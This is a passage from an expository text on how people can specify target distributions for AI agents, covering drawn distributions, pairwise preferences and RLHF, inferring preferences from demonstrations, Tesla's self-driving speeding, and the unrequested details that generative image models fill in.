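Goldstein and colleagues think that people construct an ideal distribution of retirement income when asked, rather than already having one in mind, and that a good tool can help them do it well, much as a flight simulator lets pilots try things out safely. This seems right, but it complicates the argument that only people can say what they want. If people form their answer while looking at the screen, whoever designs the screen influences the target. For example, a form that gave 2% as a typical rate of breakages would probably get a lot of answers close to 2%.

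### Drawing where the agent should go

When outcomes are positions in space, people can draw the target distribution. Algorithms for matching state marginals need only a density or samples from one, and a person can create either.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this with f-MAX, their classifier-based method. They used a short script to draw lines and points in three-dimensional space, and trained a simulated robot arm to make the positions of its tip match the drawing. The arm learned to trace a wave around an imaginary cylinder. With another drawing, it learned to push an object, though much less well than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's own reward. They also specified a uniform distribution over a region of a table, and the resulting policies pushed a block all around the region without letting it cross the boundary.

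A drawing can leave out features that don't matter. For a walking robot, someone could specify how often it should be at each point on the floor and leave its joint angles open. The drawing doesn't have to be achievable either, because the agent gets as close as it can. But when the agent can't match the whole drawing, the choice of divergence, rather than the person, determines what it gives up.

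Ni and colleagues suggest a Gaussian around the goal for reaching tasks and a uniform density for exploration. They argue that drawing the distribution is particularly useful for safety, because it may be easier to specify that the agent should never enter certain states than to find the right penalty for entering them. For the household robot, someone could shade a floor plan and leave the area around the cooker blank.

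The shading doesn't need to add up to one. Ni and colleagues show that if the method minimises the reverse KL, multiplying the target by a constant doesn't affect training. Someone can therefore mark the dining room as 35, the hall as 14 and the study as 1 without working out percentages. The targets Ni and colleagues used for the two-jointed arm had a peak at one goal or at each of two goals.

Drawing a distribution gets much harder as the number of features grows. A floor plan has two dimensions, but a laid table has a position and an angle for every object on it. Drawing a separate map for each object is easier, but it loses how the objects' positions depend on each other. If half the diners are left-handed and have their cutlery the other way round, a robot that followed the maps independently would put the knife and fork on the same side half the time.

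### Choosing between two outcomes

Few people could draw a distribution over table settings, let alone essays, but most can say which of two they prefer. Language model developers collect such choices on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

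Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that the reward model can be read as a target distribution. They start from an old assumption in psychology, the Luce choice rule. It supposes that each person has an implicit preference distribution p*, and chooses outcome A over outcome B with probability

P(A over B) = p*(A) / [p*(A) + p*(B)]

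Reward models use almost the same formula:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If a reward model predicts every choice correctly, the two expressions must be equal for every pair, so exp(r) must be proportional to p*. For example, someone with p* = (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for a tidy table, a usable one and a broken cup should choose tidy over usable 71% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score a tidy table 0.92 higher than a usable one, and the other pairs similarly determine the score for a broken cup. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives back p*.

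Dumoulin and colleagues checked the result with a simulated person whose p* had two peaks on a line from −10 to 10. They trained a small neural network on 32,768 simulated choices between random pairs of points, and it recovered both peaks. That is a lot of choices for a single dimension. The proof also assumes that the data is unlimited and that every pair has some chance of being asked about.

### A person inside a sampler

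The Luce rule also lets researchers draw samples from someone's p* without training a reward model. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard way to sample from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. A computer starts from some outcome, repeatedly proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how probable the current and proposed outcomes are. After enough steps, it visits each outcome in proportion to its probability.

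In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) replaced the computer's decision to accept or reject a proposed sample with a person's choice. Dumoulin and colleagues explain that someone who follows the Luce rule makes this choice with a suitable probability without having to state that probability.

Suppose a step starts with the usable table as the current outcome. The computer picks one of the other two outcomes at random, say the tidy table. The person sees both and says which is better. With p* as before, she picks the tidy table with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.28), or 0.71. If she does, it becomes the current outcome for the next step. If not, the usable table stays and counts again.

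The reason it works is that moves between any two outcomes balance. When the chain has settled, it is at a tidy table 70% of the time. From there, the computer proposes a broken cup on half the steps, and the person accepts it with probability 0.02 / 0.72, or about one time in 36:

0.70 × 0.5 × (0.02 / 0.72) = 0.0097

In the other direction, the chain is at a broken cup 2% of the time, and the person accepts a tidy table with probability 0.70 / 0.72:

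0.02 × 0.5 × (0.70 / 0.72) = 0.0097

As many moves go one way as the other, so the proportions stay at (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). With only three outcomes, the chain settles fast. Even if it starts from a broken cup, the probabilities are about (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) after two choices. Real tables differ in thousands of ways, so the chain would take far longer to settle.

But this calculation oddly requires the person to prefer a broken cup to a tidy table one time in 36. Someone paying attention would never choose the broken cup, and might never choose the usable table over the tidy one. The chain would then reach the tidy table and stay there, even if she'd be content with a usable table one evening in four.

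Pairwise choices therefore measure how consistently someone prefers one outcome to another, not how often they want each. The difference also matters when people are indifferent. Someone with no preference between blue and white plates will choose each half the time, which gives a target of half blue and half white, but they might be just as happy with blue plates every evening. Dumoulin and colleagues themselves say it isn't obvious that an agent should reproduce the implicit preference distribution, even if people follow the Luce rule. To find out what proportions someone wants, it would make more sense to ask them to compare two months of tables than two single tables.

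### When choices don't follow the rule

The Luce rule can also fail when one kind of outcome has many more variants than another. Suppose the 0.70 for a tidy table is spread evenly over a thousand slightly different tidy tables, while every broken cup counts as the same outcome. Each tidy table then has a probability of 0.0007. Under the Luce rule, a person comparing one of them with a broken cup should choose the broken cup 97% of the time.

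Dumoulin and colleagues found this problem in text. They trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used it as a simulated person who likes long sentences. There are far more possible long sentences than short ones, so the model gives each long one a tiny probability. Under the Luce rule, the simulated person therefore chose short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time. Adjusting each sentence's probability for its length before applying the rule reduced this to 5%. Length is an obvious thing to adjust for in text, but tables have no obvious equivalent.

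They also prove a more general result for a family of choice rules, including the one adjusted for length. Training recovers p* exactly if the person and the model follow the same rule. If they don't, it can converge to something else. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, can produce a blend of the person's distribution and the pretrained model's.

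Combining choices from several people causes a different kind of failure. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people tasting coffee, one of whom likes it iced while the other likes it hot. Researchers record which of two cups each taster prefers, but not who made the choice. To see what happens, give the two people these distributions and let each make half the choices:

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
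|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second person | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.455 |
| Distribution fitted to their pooled choices | 0.335 | 0.33 | 0.335 |

In an illustrative example, one person chooses iced coffee over lukewarm 91% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, so their pooled choices are split almost exactly 50/50. The same happens when they choose between hot and lukewarm. A reward model that assumes all the choices came from one person rates the three options about equally, and lukewarm coffee's share rises from 9% to 33% even though neither person likes it. In Dumoulin and colleagues' simulation, the trained model likewise served lukewarm coffee to both people.

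They got a similar result with language models. When they pooled choices from a simulated person who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, the trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either person would have. When the choices came from one simulated person who liked both, the model correctly learned to write both. In the coffee example, they also separated the two people's preferences without knowing who had made which choice, but the technique didn't work on text.

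Asking each person for a whole distribution would avoid this failure, because distributions can be averaged directly. The failure matters more for companies that train language models, because they collect choices from many people.

### Treating alignment as distribution learning

Dumoulin and colleagues set out to explain what existing reward models learn. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) goes further and makes a target distribution the starting point for training language models. It assumes that there is an ideal model with response probabilities p*, and that people choose response A over response B with probability

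P(A over B) = p*(A)^γ / [p*(A)^γ + p*(B)^γ]

With γ = 1, this is the Luce rule. A smaller γ means that people's choices depend less strongly on the difference in probability.

The paper uses this assumption to criticise the standard RLHF objective, which maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original language model. Normally, training should depend less on the original model as data accumulates, so β should shrink towards zero. But the language model collapses to the highest-reward response if β reaches zero, and it can't move far from the original model if β stays fixed, however many choices people supply. The paper proposes adding the entropy of the responses, multiplied by γ, to the objective. Without the β term, training then minimises the reverse KL to the target, as the matching robot does.

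*Beyond RLHF* proves an upper limit on the corrected method's error that halves when the number of comparisons doubles. The proof assumes that training could in principle produce the ideal model, and that the responses people compare cover the relevant possibilities well enough. In a small simulation, the error of standard RLHF levelled off while that of the corrected method kept falling.

The practical gains were small. On a standard summarisation task, GPT-4 chose the corrected method's summaries over human-written ones 73% of the time for a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 84% for one with 6.9 billion. Standard RLHF scored 72% and 82%, with standard deviations of around one point. Like the scores in the imitation tests, these percentages measure quality, not how closely the outputs match a target distribution.

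The exponent γ is a problem because people's choices only reveal p* raised to the power γ, so the same choices fit many different targets. Halving γ has the same effect as doubling the table-laying robot's rewards. If the choices fit a target in which a cup breaks one evening in 50, then with γ halved they fit one in which a cup breaks about one evening in 1,400. In *Beyond RLHF*, engineers choose γ, typically between 0 and 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the need for someone to decide how often cups should break.

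### Picking examples of success

Sometimes the easiest way to explain a goal is to give examples of it achieved. For example, a person could photograph fifty well-laid tables without showing how to lay one. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with a method that estimates the probability that a state is a success and trains the agent to make success likely.

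The simplest version is to train a classifier on successes and failures and use its output as a reward. But an agent that practises long enough tends to find states that look nothing like the training examples and that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Fu and colleagues therefore keep retraining the classifier, using the agent's own recent states as the negative examples. Gao and colleagues trained their discriminators the same way, but with edited photographs instead of examples chosen by a person.

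*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had the robot occasionally show a person a state that the classifier rated highly and ask whether it was a success. The person's answers correct the classifier where the robot is most likely to exploit it. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) dropped the separate reward and trained the agent to predict directly whether its actions would lead to a state like the examples.

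It isn't always clear what the proportions in a set of examples mean. Suppose 40 of the fifty photographs show blue plates and ten show white ones, because the household owns more blue plates. If the photographs are samples from the target, the robot should use blue plates 80% of the time. If they only illustrate what counts as success, Bayes' rule gives a different answer:

P(success | x) = P(success) · P(x | success) / P(x)

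Here x is the colour of the plates. If 80% of the household's tables have blue plates, whether well laid or not, then P(x | success) and P(x) are equal for both colours. Colour then has no effect on success, and the robot can use either. The photographs would look the same if colour did matter, so the person has to say whether the proportions matter.

Success examples also don't show how bad different failures are. None of the fifty photographs shows a crooked fork or a broken cup. A classifier may score both close to zero, and a robot that can't lay the table perfectly would then have little reason to prefer the crooked fork. Asking a person to choose between the two just once would be enough to establish which is worse.

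## Whether how often people do something shows how much they want it

Fitting a target to demonstrations treats a record of what people did as a statement of what an agent should do. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People act on what they want.
2. They therefore bring about better outcomes more often than worse ones.
3. The frequency of an outcome can therefore serve as its probability in the target.

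Many methods for inferring rewards from behaviour make step 2 exact by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. The same formula turned the table-laying robot's rewards into a target, and inverting it turns frequencies into values. If a household's tables turn out in the proportions (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), the formula implies that the household values a tidy table 3.56 more than a broken cup.

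Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that noisy rationality explains some data on human behaviour fairly well but gives wrong answers when people keep making the same mistake. Suppose a clumsier household has the proportions (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The formula now puts a tidy table only 1.79 above a broken cup, so people who break five times as many cups appear to mind half as much, when they may well mind more.

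### Habit, means, luck and old circumstances

Besides making mistakes, people do many things out of habit, without asking whether they still want the result. Some of the savers in Benartzi and Thaler's study may have kept their investments out of habit.

People also want things they can't have. If a family eats off paper plates because it can't afford china, recordings of its dinners will never show china, and a robot trained on them would leave a new set in the cupboard. Recordings can also be out of date. If most of them come from years when the family used plastic cups while a child was small, the robot will still put out plastic cups when the child is fifteen.

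Luck affects the rare outcomes most. If the true rate of breakages is 2%, 200 recorded evenings have about a one in seven chance of containing at most one breakage or at least eight. The fitted target could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, even though nobody's wishes or skills had changed.

Frequencies are still evidence of what people want, and they put the three outcomes for the table in the right order. When a task is easy and people can do it however they like, such as choosing which side of the plate the fork goes on, what they usually do is a good guide to what they want. The sizes of the probabilities are much less reliable than their order, but a matching agent uses all of them. An agent that matches (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) every evening will break about seven cups a year, even though the people in the recordings were trying not to break any.

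An agent that minimises cross-entropy, and so seeks only the most probable outcome, avoids this if it can reliably lay a tidy table. But it relies on people usually getting things right. If 60% of drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the matching agent speeds 60% of the time, while the cross-entropy agent always speeds.

### Agents that learned to seek holes

Some active inference researchers defend learning preferences from frequency on other grounds. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, argue that an agent can learn which outcomes it can achieve and adopt those as its preferences, since achievable outcomes are the ones that keep it viable in its environment. This makes some sense for animals, because a living animal's usual body temperature must be one it can survive.

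Sajid and colleagues tried the idea in a simulation of a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. Falling in the hole normally counts as failure. They removed all the agent's preferences and let it build new ones by counting what happened to it. To see roughly how this works, give the hole and the Frisbee a count of one each, so that the agent prefers them equally. After one fall, the counts are two and one, and the hole's share of the preference is 0.67. After ten falls, it is 0.92. Each fall makes the agent more inclined to go back, which leads to more falls. (The agent in the simulation kept separate counts for each time step.)

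The experiment was repeated ten times for each of two kinds of outcome. Agents that first encountered the hole came to seek holes, and agents that repeatedly found the Frisbee came to seek Frisbees. In another test, agents with no preferences, and no way of learning any, reached the Frisbee about half the time. So an agent probably had about an even chance of ending up seeking holes.

Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and keeps it up, so they don't consider the hole-seeking agents a failure. But they accept that learning to like holes is clearly undesirable when someone has a particular problem for the agent to solve, as buyers of household robots do.

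The simulation is a clean test of step 3, because the agents started with no preferences and counting still gave them a goal. However, they learned from their own histories, not from people's, so the simulation doesn't test demonstration fitting.

A hole is also a square that the agent can't leave. Targets based on state marginals have a similar weakness, because people spend a lot of time in situations that are hard to leave. A target fitted to a commuter's days would include an hour of traffic jams.

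### Cars that exceed the speed limit

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), often speeds. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for approval in Europe, describes the system's neural network as learning to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also asks in it for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. The company examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle around it.

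A car that had learned to speed from other drivers would behave this way, but Tesla doesn't say that its system learned to do so. The request describes the system as adjusting its own maximum speed, and engineers could have added a rule for that.

Independent tests also leave it unclear why the car speeds. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports on tests by johanna.be, a Belgian mobility organisation. The car exceeded the limit in 55% of the cases tested in 30 km/h zones, where it averaged 44 km/h. But its screen showed a limit of 50 km/h in 90% of those zones, even when it had correctly read a 30 km/h sign moments earlier. It may therefore have been following the wrong limit rather than copying human drivers. A better test would train the same network only on drivers who keep to the limit and check whether it still speeds.

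People also disagree about whether this speeding is a mistake. Tesla presents it as driving at an appropriate speed for the traffic. According to Jalopnik, the European Transport Safety Council wants governments to reject the feature and says it breaks UN and EU rules. More footage of human drivers wouldn't settle the matter, because it wouldn't show why they speed. Someone who does 44 in a 30 zone might want to get home sooner, might dislike holding up the car behind, or might not have noticed the sign.

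### Different wants behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this problem. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. So even a complete record of behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

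Applied to someone who lays the table and occasionally breaks a cup, their argument allows all of these explanations:

| What the person wants | How they go about it |
|---|---|
| Tidy tables and whole cups | Competently, with occasional accidents |
| Messy tables and broken cups | By aiming for the opposite of what they want, with occasional accidents |
| Nothing at all | By following a fixed routine |
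| To do exactly what they did | Perfectly |

The last row is close to what demonstration fitting assumes. If log p* is the reward and p* is how often people produced each outcome, then the people and a matching agent that reproduces their behaviour both score perfectly, and nothing the people did in the recordings counts as a mistake.

An agent that picks the wrong explanation can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as regret, the difference between the best achievable result and what the agent achieves. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. That reward function could be the correct one, since the person's behaviour alone rules out none. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

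Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last two rows of the table are then about as simple as an explanation can be, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. The second row is the first with two signs reversed, which adds almost nothing to its length. But a sensible explanation is more complex, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

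The weak point is the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the others, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for only informally and call a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a sensible explanation could be very complicated too and still be the shortest way to produce it. If brains contain something like goals and a flawed planner, describing those might take less space than describing the behaviour in any other way. The argument may also prove too much. Someone could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and a similar argument would then suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate laws of nature from starting conditions.

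These are good objections to the conjecture, but they don't rule out the second row. Explaining the behaviour with the signs reversed takes only slightly more code, so simplicity is at most a weak reason to reject that row. All the rows predict what someone will do equally well, but a robot that acts on their behalf needs the correct one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions constantly, and often agree about who is being irrational. For the table, "nobody wants broken cups" is enough to rule out the second row. The recordings would not supply this assumption even if they showed someone swearing and fetching a dustpan, because swearing is also behaviour, and treating it as a sign of regret takes another assumption about how people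 express what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, so the need for it is easy to overlook.

### Dropping bad outcomes and sharpening the rest

The simplest fix is to remove bad demonstrations before fitting the target. Another is to sharpen the target by raising each probability to a power greater than one and rescaling them to sum to one, which favours common outcomes over rare ones.

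| Repair | Tidy | Usable | Broken cup | How often a cup breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | One evening in 50 |
| Drop the breakages | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | Never |
| Square and rescale | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.0007 | One evening in about 1,400 |
| Cube and rescale | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.00002 | One evening in about 46,000 |

Someone has to say which outcomes are bad before they can be dropped, and Tesla employs people for this kind of work. The Robot Report says Tesla employees picked out the best drivers and trained the company's self-driving system to drive like them. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* (2026), hundreds of workers in a Utah office label good and bad driving in clips from cars using the system, and the cars in those clips often speed. Reuters relied on former employees' descriptions and didn't see the clips,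 and the clips may not be typical of how the cars drive. But if the system did learn to speed from people, choosing good drivers evidently wasn't enough to prevent it, perhaps because good drivers speed too.

Dropping whole demonstrations also discards whatever was good about them. Suppose the household used its crystal glasses on 20 of the 200 evenings, and all four breakages happened on those evenings. Dropping the four evenings with breakages leaves crystal on 16 of 196, so its share falls from 10% to about 8%. The robot will bring out the crystal a little less often, although nobody objected to it.

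Sharpening needs no labels, but it reduces harmless variety along with mistakes. If one table in ten has the cutlery arranged for a left-handed diner, squaring cuts that to one in 82. Sharpening also makes common mistakes more common. If 60% of drivers speed, squaring raises the figure to 69%. Sharpening depends on step 2 even more than plain fitting does, because it gives extra weight to outcomes that are already frequent. Someone still has to choose the power and judge that what people do most often is what they should do.

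### Purifying shaky demonstrations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, try to correct flawed demonstrations instead of discarding them. They start with a few demonstrations that they know to be optimal and a larger number that aren't. They train a diffusion model on the states and actions in the optimal ones, then deliberately add noise to each flawed example x:

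noisy x = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here ε is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion model removes the noise, and because it was trained only on good examples, it should also remove some of the original flaw.

For instance, a fork might be one unit away from where it should be, with ε having a standard deviation of one unit. With a = 0.64, the noisy versions of a well-placed and a badly placed fork are centred 0.8 units apart, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the KL divergence between them is 0.89. With a = 0.04, the divergence is only 0.02. The noisy versions are then almost indistinguishable, so the diffusion model will put both forks in a good position. Wang and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the optimal and flawed distributions closer together in this way.

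But too much noise also erases everything else about the example. The output is then a new sample from a model trained on only a few optimal demonstrations, and it loses the variety of the larger set. Wang and colleagues look for a noise level in between, and report that their method works well on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

The method relies on the assumption that flaws in the demonstrations come mainly from small disturbances during recording. This assumption fits accidental errors, such as those from a shaky hand, better than it fits bad habits. If the people who chose the "optimal" demonstrations all speed, the diffusion model will treat speeding as normal and leave it in. The method needs less human judgement than labelling every demonstration, but it depends heavily on a few choices.

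### Ranking demonstrations

Someone without optimal demonstrations may still be able to say which of the existing ones are better. Wang and colleagues describe T-REX, a 2019 method that learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The ranking has to be accurate, but the demonstrations can be poor, and an agent trained on the reward can still do better than all of them.

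Suppose a person ranks three tables on which the fork is 6, 4 and 2 cm out of place. A reward function that rises as the error shrinks will be highest at 0 cm, even though the fork was out of place on all three tables. But if the place settings on those tables were also 30, 25 and 20 cm apart, the learned reward might instead keep rising as the settings get closer, until the plates overlap. Both rewards fit the person's ranking perfectly within the range of the demonstrations, so finding the mistake would take another judgement from the person about a table outside that range.

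D-REX, a later method, generates its own rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It rules out the person who wants broken cups but aims for whole ones, because noise would break more cups and so give that person a better result. D-REX doesn't identify mistakes that people make consistently. If the demonstrator speeds smoothly, adding noise makes the imitated driving swerve, and D-REX will rank the smooth speeding higher.

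A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so it doesn't determine the scale of the reward. All four rows of the table of repairs rank a tidy table first, a usable one second and a broken cup last, so a person's ranking of the three outcomes fits every row equally well.

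## What generative models fill in that nobody asked for

The prompt "a laid table" doesn't specify the number of places, the colour of the plates, whether there is a wine glass, or the country. An image model fills in these details with whatever usually accompanied such words in its training data. This is much of the model's appeal, and Kapelyukh and colleagues deliberately kept their robot's prompts short so that DALL-E 2 would supply the most natural arrangement. But once the picture becomes a goal, the robot may try to reproduce every detail in it, including those the prompt left out.

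### How a filled-in detail becomes part of the goal

Write a for the features that the prompt ℓ mentions and b for everything else in the picture. Then

p*(a, b) = p_θ(a | ℓ) · p_θ(b | a, ℓ)

The person who writes the prompt mostly controls the first factor, while the second comes largely from the training data. The agent uses only their product, so it can't tell them apart.

This has odd consequences for an agent that seeks the most probable outcome, with log p* as its reward. That reward is 3.56 higher for a tidy table than for a broken cup. Suppose 80% of generated tables have a wine glass, 80% a folded napkin and 80% a candle, and that these details are independent of each other and of breakages. Including one of them adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the reward. Including all three adds 4.16, which is more than the 3.56 lost by breaking a cup, so a robot that had to choose would break the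 cup to include them.

People can often tell which details to ignore. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Tutorial*, gave 24 people augmented-reality headsets showing goal images and videos generated from views of their workspace. One participant rejected an extra cup in the picture because there was only one real cup. But another treated the goal image as an exact standard and redid steps until the scene matched it. A robot that compares its camera view with a picture will also try to match every detail unless someone specifies which ones count.

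### Whose table the model lays

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures that five open image models made from prompts naming one of six countries with pictures they made from prompts naming no country. The pictures from prompts without a country most resembled the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892. That is about the same as the similarity between the pictures for China and Korea (0.888) or Kenya and Nigeria (0.864). The pictures from prompts without a country also looked modern more often than traditional.

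Commercial systems also often pass the prompt to a language model that rewrites it, usually without showing the user the result. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, tested this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first without a country and then for 31 combinations of country and language. Naming the United States changed the rewritten prompt least in all three systems, with an average distance of 0.21 to 0.31 from the version without a country. For Finland, in Finnish, the distance reached 0.47. Language may explain part of this gap, because the American prompts and those without a country were both in English.

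These studies didn't test laid tables, but their results suggest that a model asked for one, with no style specified, would usually produce a Western one. In *Set It Up* (2025), which is about robots that arrange objects, the request for a Western table comes with a serving plate, napkin, knife, fork and spoon, while the request for a ramen table comes with a bowl, chopsticks and a spoon. An American household could probably leave the style unspecified, but a household that eats with chopsticks would have to mention it.

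Asking for a Western table doesn't guarantee a correct one, either. Wu and colleagues had people lay a Western dinner table as one of four tasks. Six of the 12 people with generated guidance placed the dessert spoon correctly, compared with 10 of the 12 who followed frames and clips from YouTube tutorials, and the counts were the same for the dessert fork. These numbers are small, and generated guidance improved the quality of people's work across all four tasks combined. Wu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary tutorial may be more reliable when the right answer is a fixed convention.

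The prompt also affects objects that it doesn't mention. Suppose a diner keeps a pill box beside their plate. Few pictures of laid tables contain one, so p* gives a table with a pill box a tiny probability, and a robot that matches whole pictures has a reason to remove the box. If most pictures contain a wine glass, the robot has a reason to fetch one, even if nobody in the household drinks. Kapelyukh and colleagues' robot writes a prompt that lists every object it detects, which would protect the pill box if the robot detects it.

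### Photographed tables and ordinary ones

People photograph some tables much more often than others. If c(x) is how often people photograph and share a scene x, then

p_photo(x) ∝ p_world(x) · c(x)

A model that learned its training pictures perfectly would reproduce p_photo, not p_world, and neither of these says what a household wants. To see how far apart they can be, suppose people share formal tables 20 times as often as everyday ones, and tables with a broken cup half as often:

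| Table | Share of real dinners | Share of pictures | Share the household wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Formal | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.02 |
| Broken cup | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 |

A robot that matched the pictures would lay a formal table on about 188 evenings a year, though the household wanted one on about seven. It would also break fewer cups than a robot that matched real dinners. People tend to photograph things they are pleased with, so pictures can be a better guide to what they want than their behaviour. But pictures are a poor guide when people photograph something because it is unusual.

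Urman and colleagues found the same sort of distortion in text. For Swiss and Nordic prompts, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. The rewrites added snow to prompts about Finnish politics and advertising, and "pyramid" and "sphinx" were among the most distinctive additions for Egypt. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants explained that stereotyped pictures of Switzerland reflected an idealised image that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. The equivalent for the household robot would be a table that looks like one on a restaurant's website.

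### Less variety after tuning

Developers often tune image models on human ratings, much as they tune language models. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the distribution that standard RLHF aims for:

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

Here π_ref is the model before tuning, R is the predicted rating, and β is again the weight on staying close to the original. With a small β, this reweighting turns slight differences in rating into large differences in probability. Suppose one generated table in ten has its cutlery arranged for a left-handed diner, and raters, most of them right-handed, score those tables 0.3 lower. With β = 0.1, the share of left-handed tables falls to about one in 180. If β is zero, the model can put all its probability on one picture, even when others have the same rating.

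*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) measured the variety of images generated from the same prompt before and after reinforcement learning. The average distance between images fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Among correct images alone it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the model had lost legitimate variety, not just the variety that comes from failed images. The tests covered skills such as counting objects, so they don't isolate the effect of human ratings. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes a tendency for models tuned to human preferences to collapse towards a single output. Its remedy, which rewards variety during tuning, gave 4% to 81% more variety at the same level of alignment with those preferences.

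*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models' outputs can be too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data, and that further fine-tuning can correct either error. This requires data with the right amount of variety, which for a goal means already having examples of the target.

When a generative model produces only one table arrangement, an agent that seeks only the most probable arrangement loses little, provided that the one produced suits the household. An agent that tries to match the full distribution loses all the alternatives it was supposed to produce, as does a robot that generates several images in the hope of finding an arrangement that works around an obstacle.

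### Edits that change other things

Image-editing models often change things the instruction didn't mention, even though editing a photograph of the real table should leave less to fill in, because most of the picture already exists. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, give examples such as a model that is asked to add glasses and also alters the person's hair and skin. *PaintBench* (2026) reports a "pervasive over-editing tendency" in tests of 11 editors, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

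*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) counted about 25 unrequested edits for every 100 instructions. Many came from associations in the training data. For example, when asked for a bob cut, models often straightened the hair too. Similarly, a table editor could add a bottle when asked for a wine glass.

Suppose a person asks for a fork to the left of the plate, and the edited picture also shows a vase in a new place and no salt. The robot detects three differences between the picture and the table, and nothing indicates that the person asked only for the fork. It may move the vase and put the salt away.

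Such changes can build up over a chain of edits. At the rate measured for faces, laying a table in six edits would introduce one or two unrequested changes. Wu and colleagues' system also predicted ahead through a chain of edits. When predicting how to empty a tray, it added extra gloves to one picture and left a kettle out of another. Automatic checks may miss the damage. In *Exposing Blindspots*, after five rounds of edits meant to represent a particular country, people's ratings fell sharply, while a standard score for how well the picture matches the text stayed level or rose slightly.

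Generated videos can add actions as well as objects. One clip of a yoga pose included body and foot adjustments that weren't in the instruction. Wu and colleagues found at least one fault in 82 of 90 videos and 67 of 86 images, although they counted every kind of fault, including failures to make the requested change. Newer, lighter models did no better than models from four months earlier.

Strong editors do much better on simple pictures, which have far less to preserve than a real dining table. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) used tasks such as marking where two lines cross. Nano Banana Pro made the right change in 53.0% of cases, and its score fell only to 48.7% when it also had to preserve the rest of the picture. About one in twelve of its successful edits therefore spoiled something else.

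### Longer prompts and more samples

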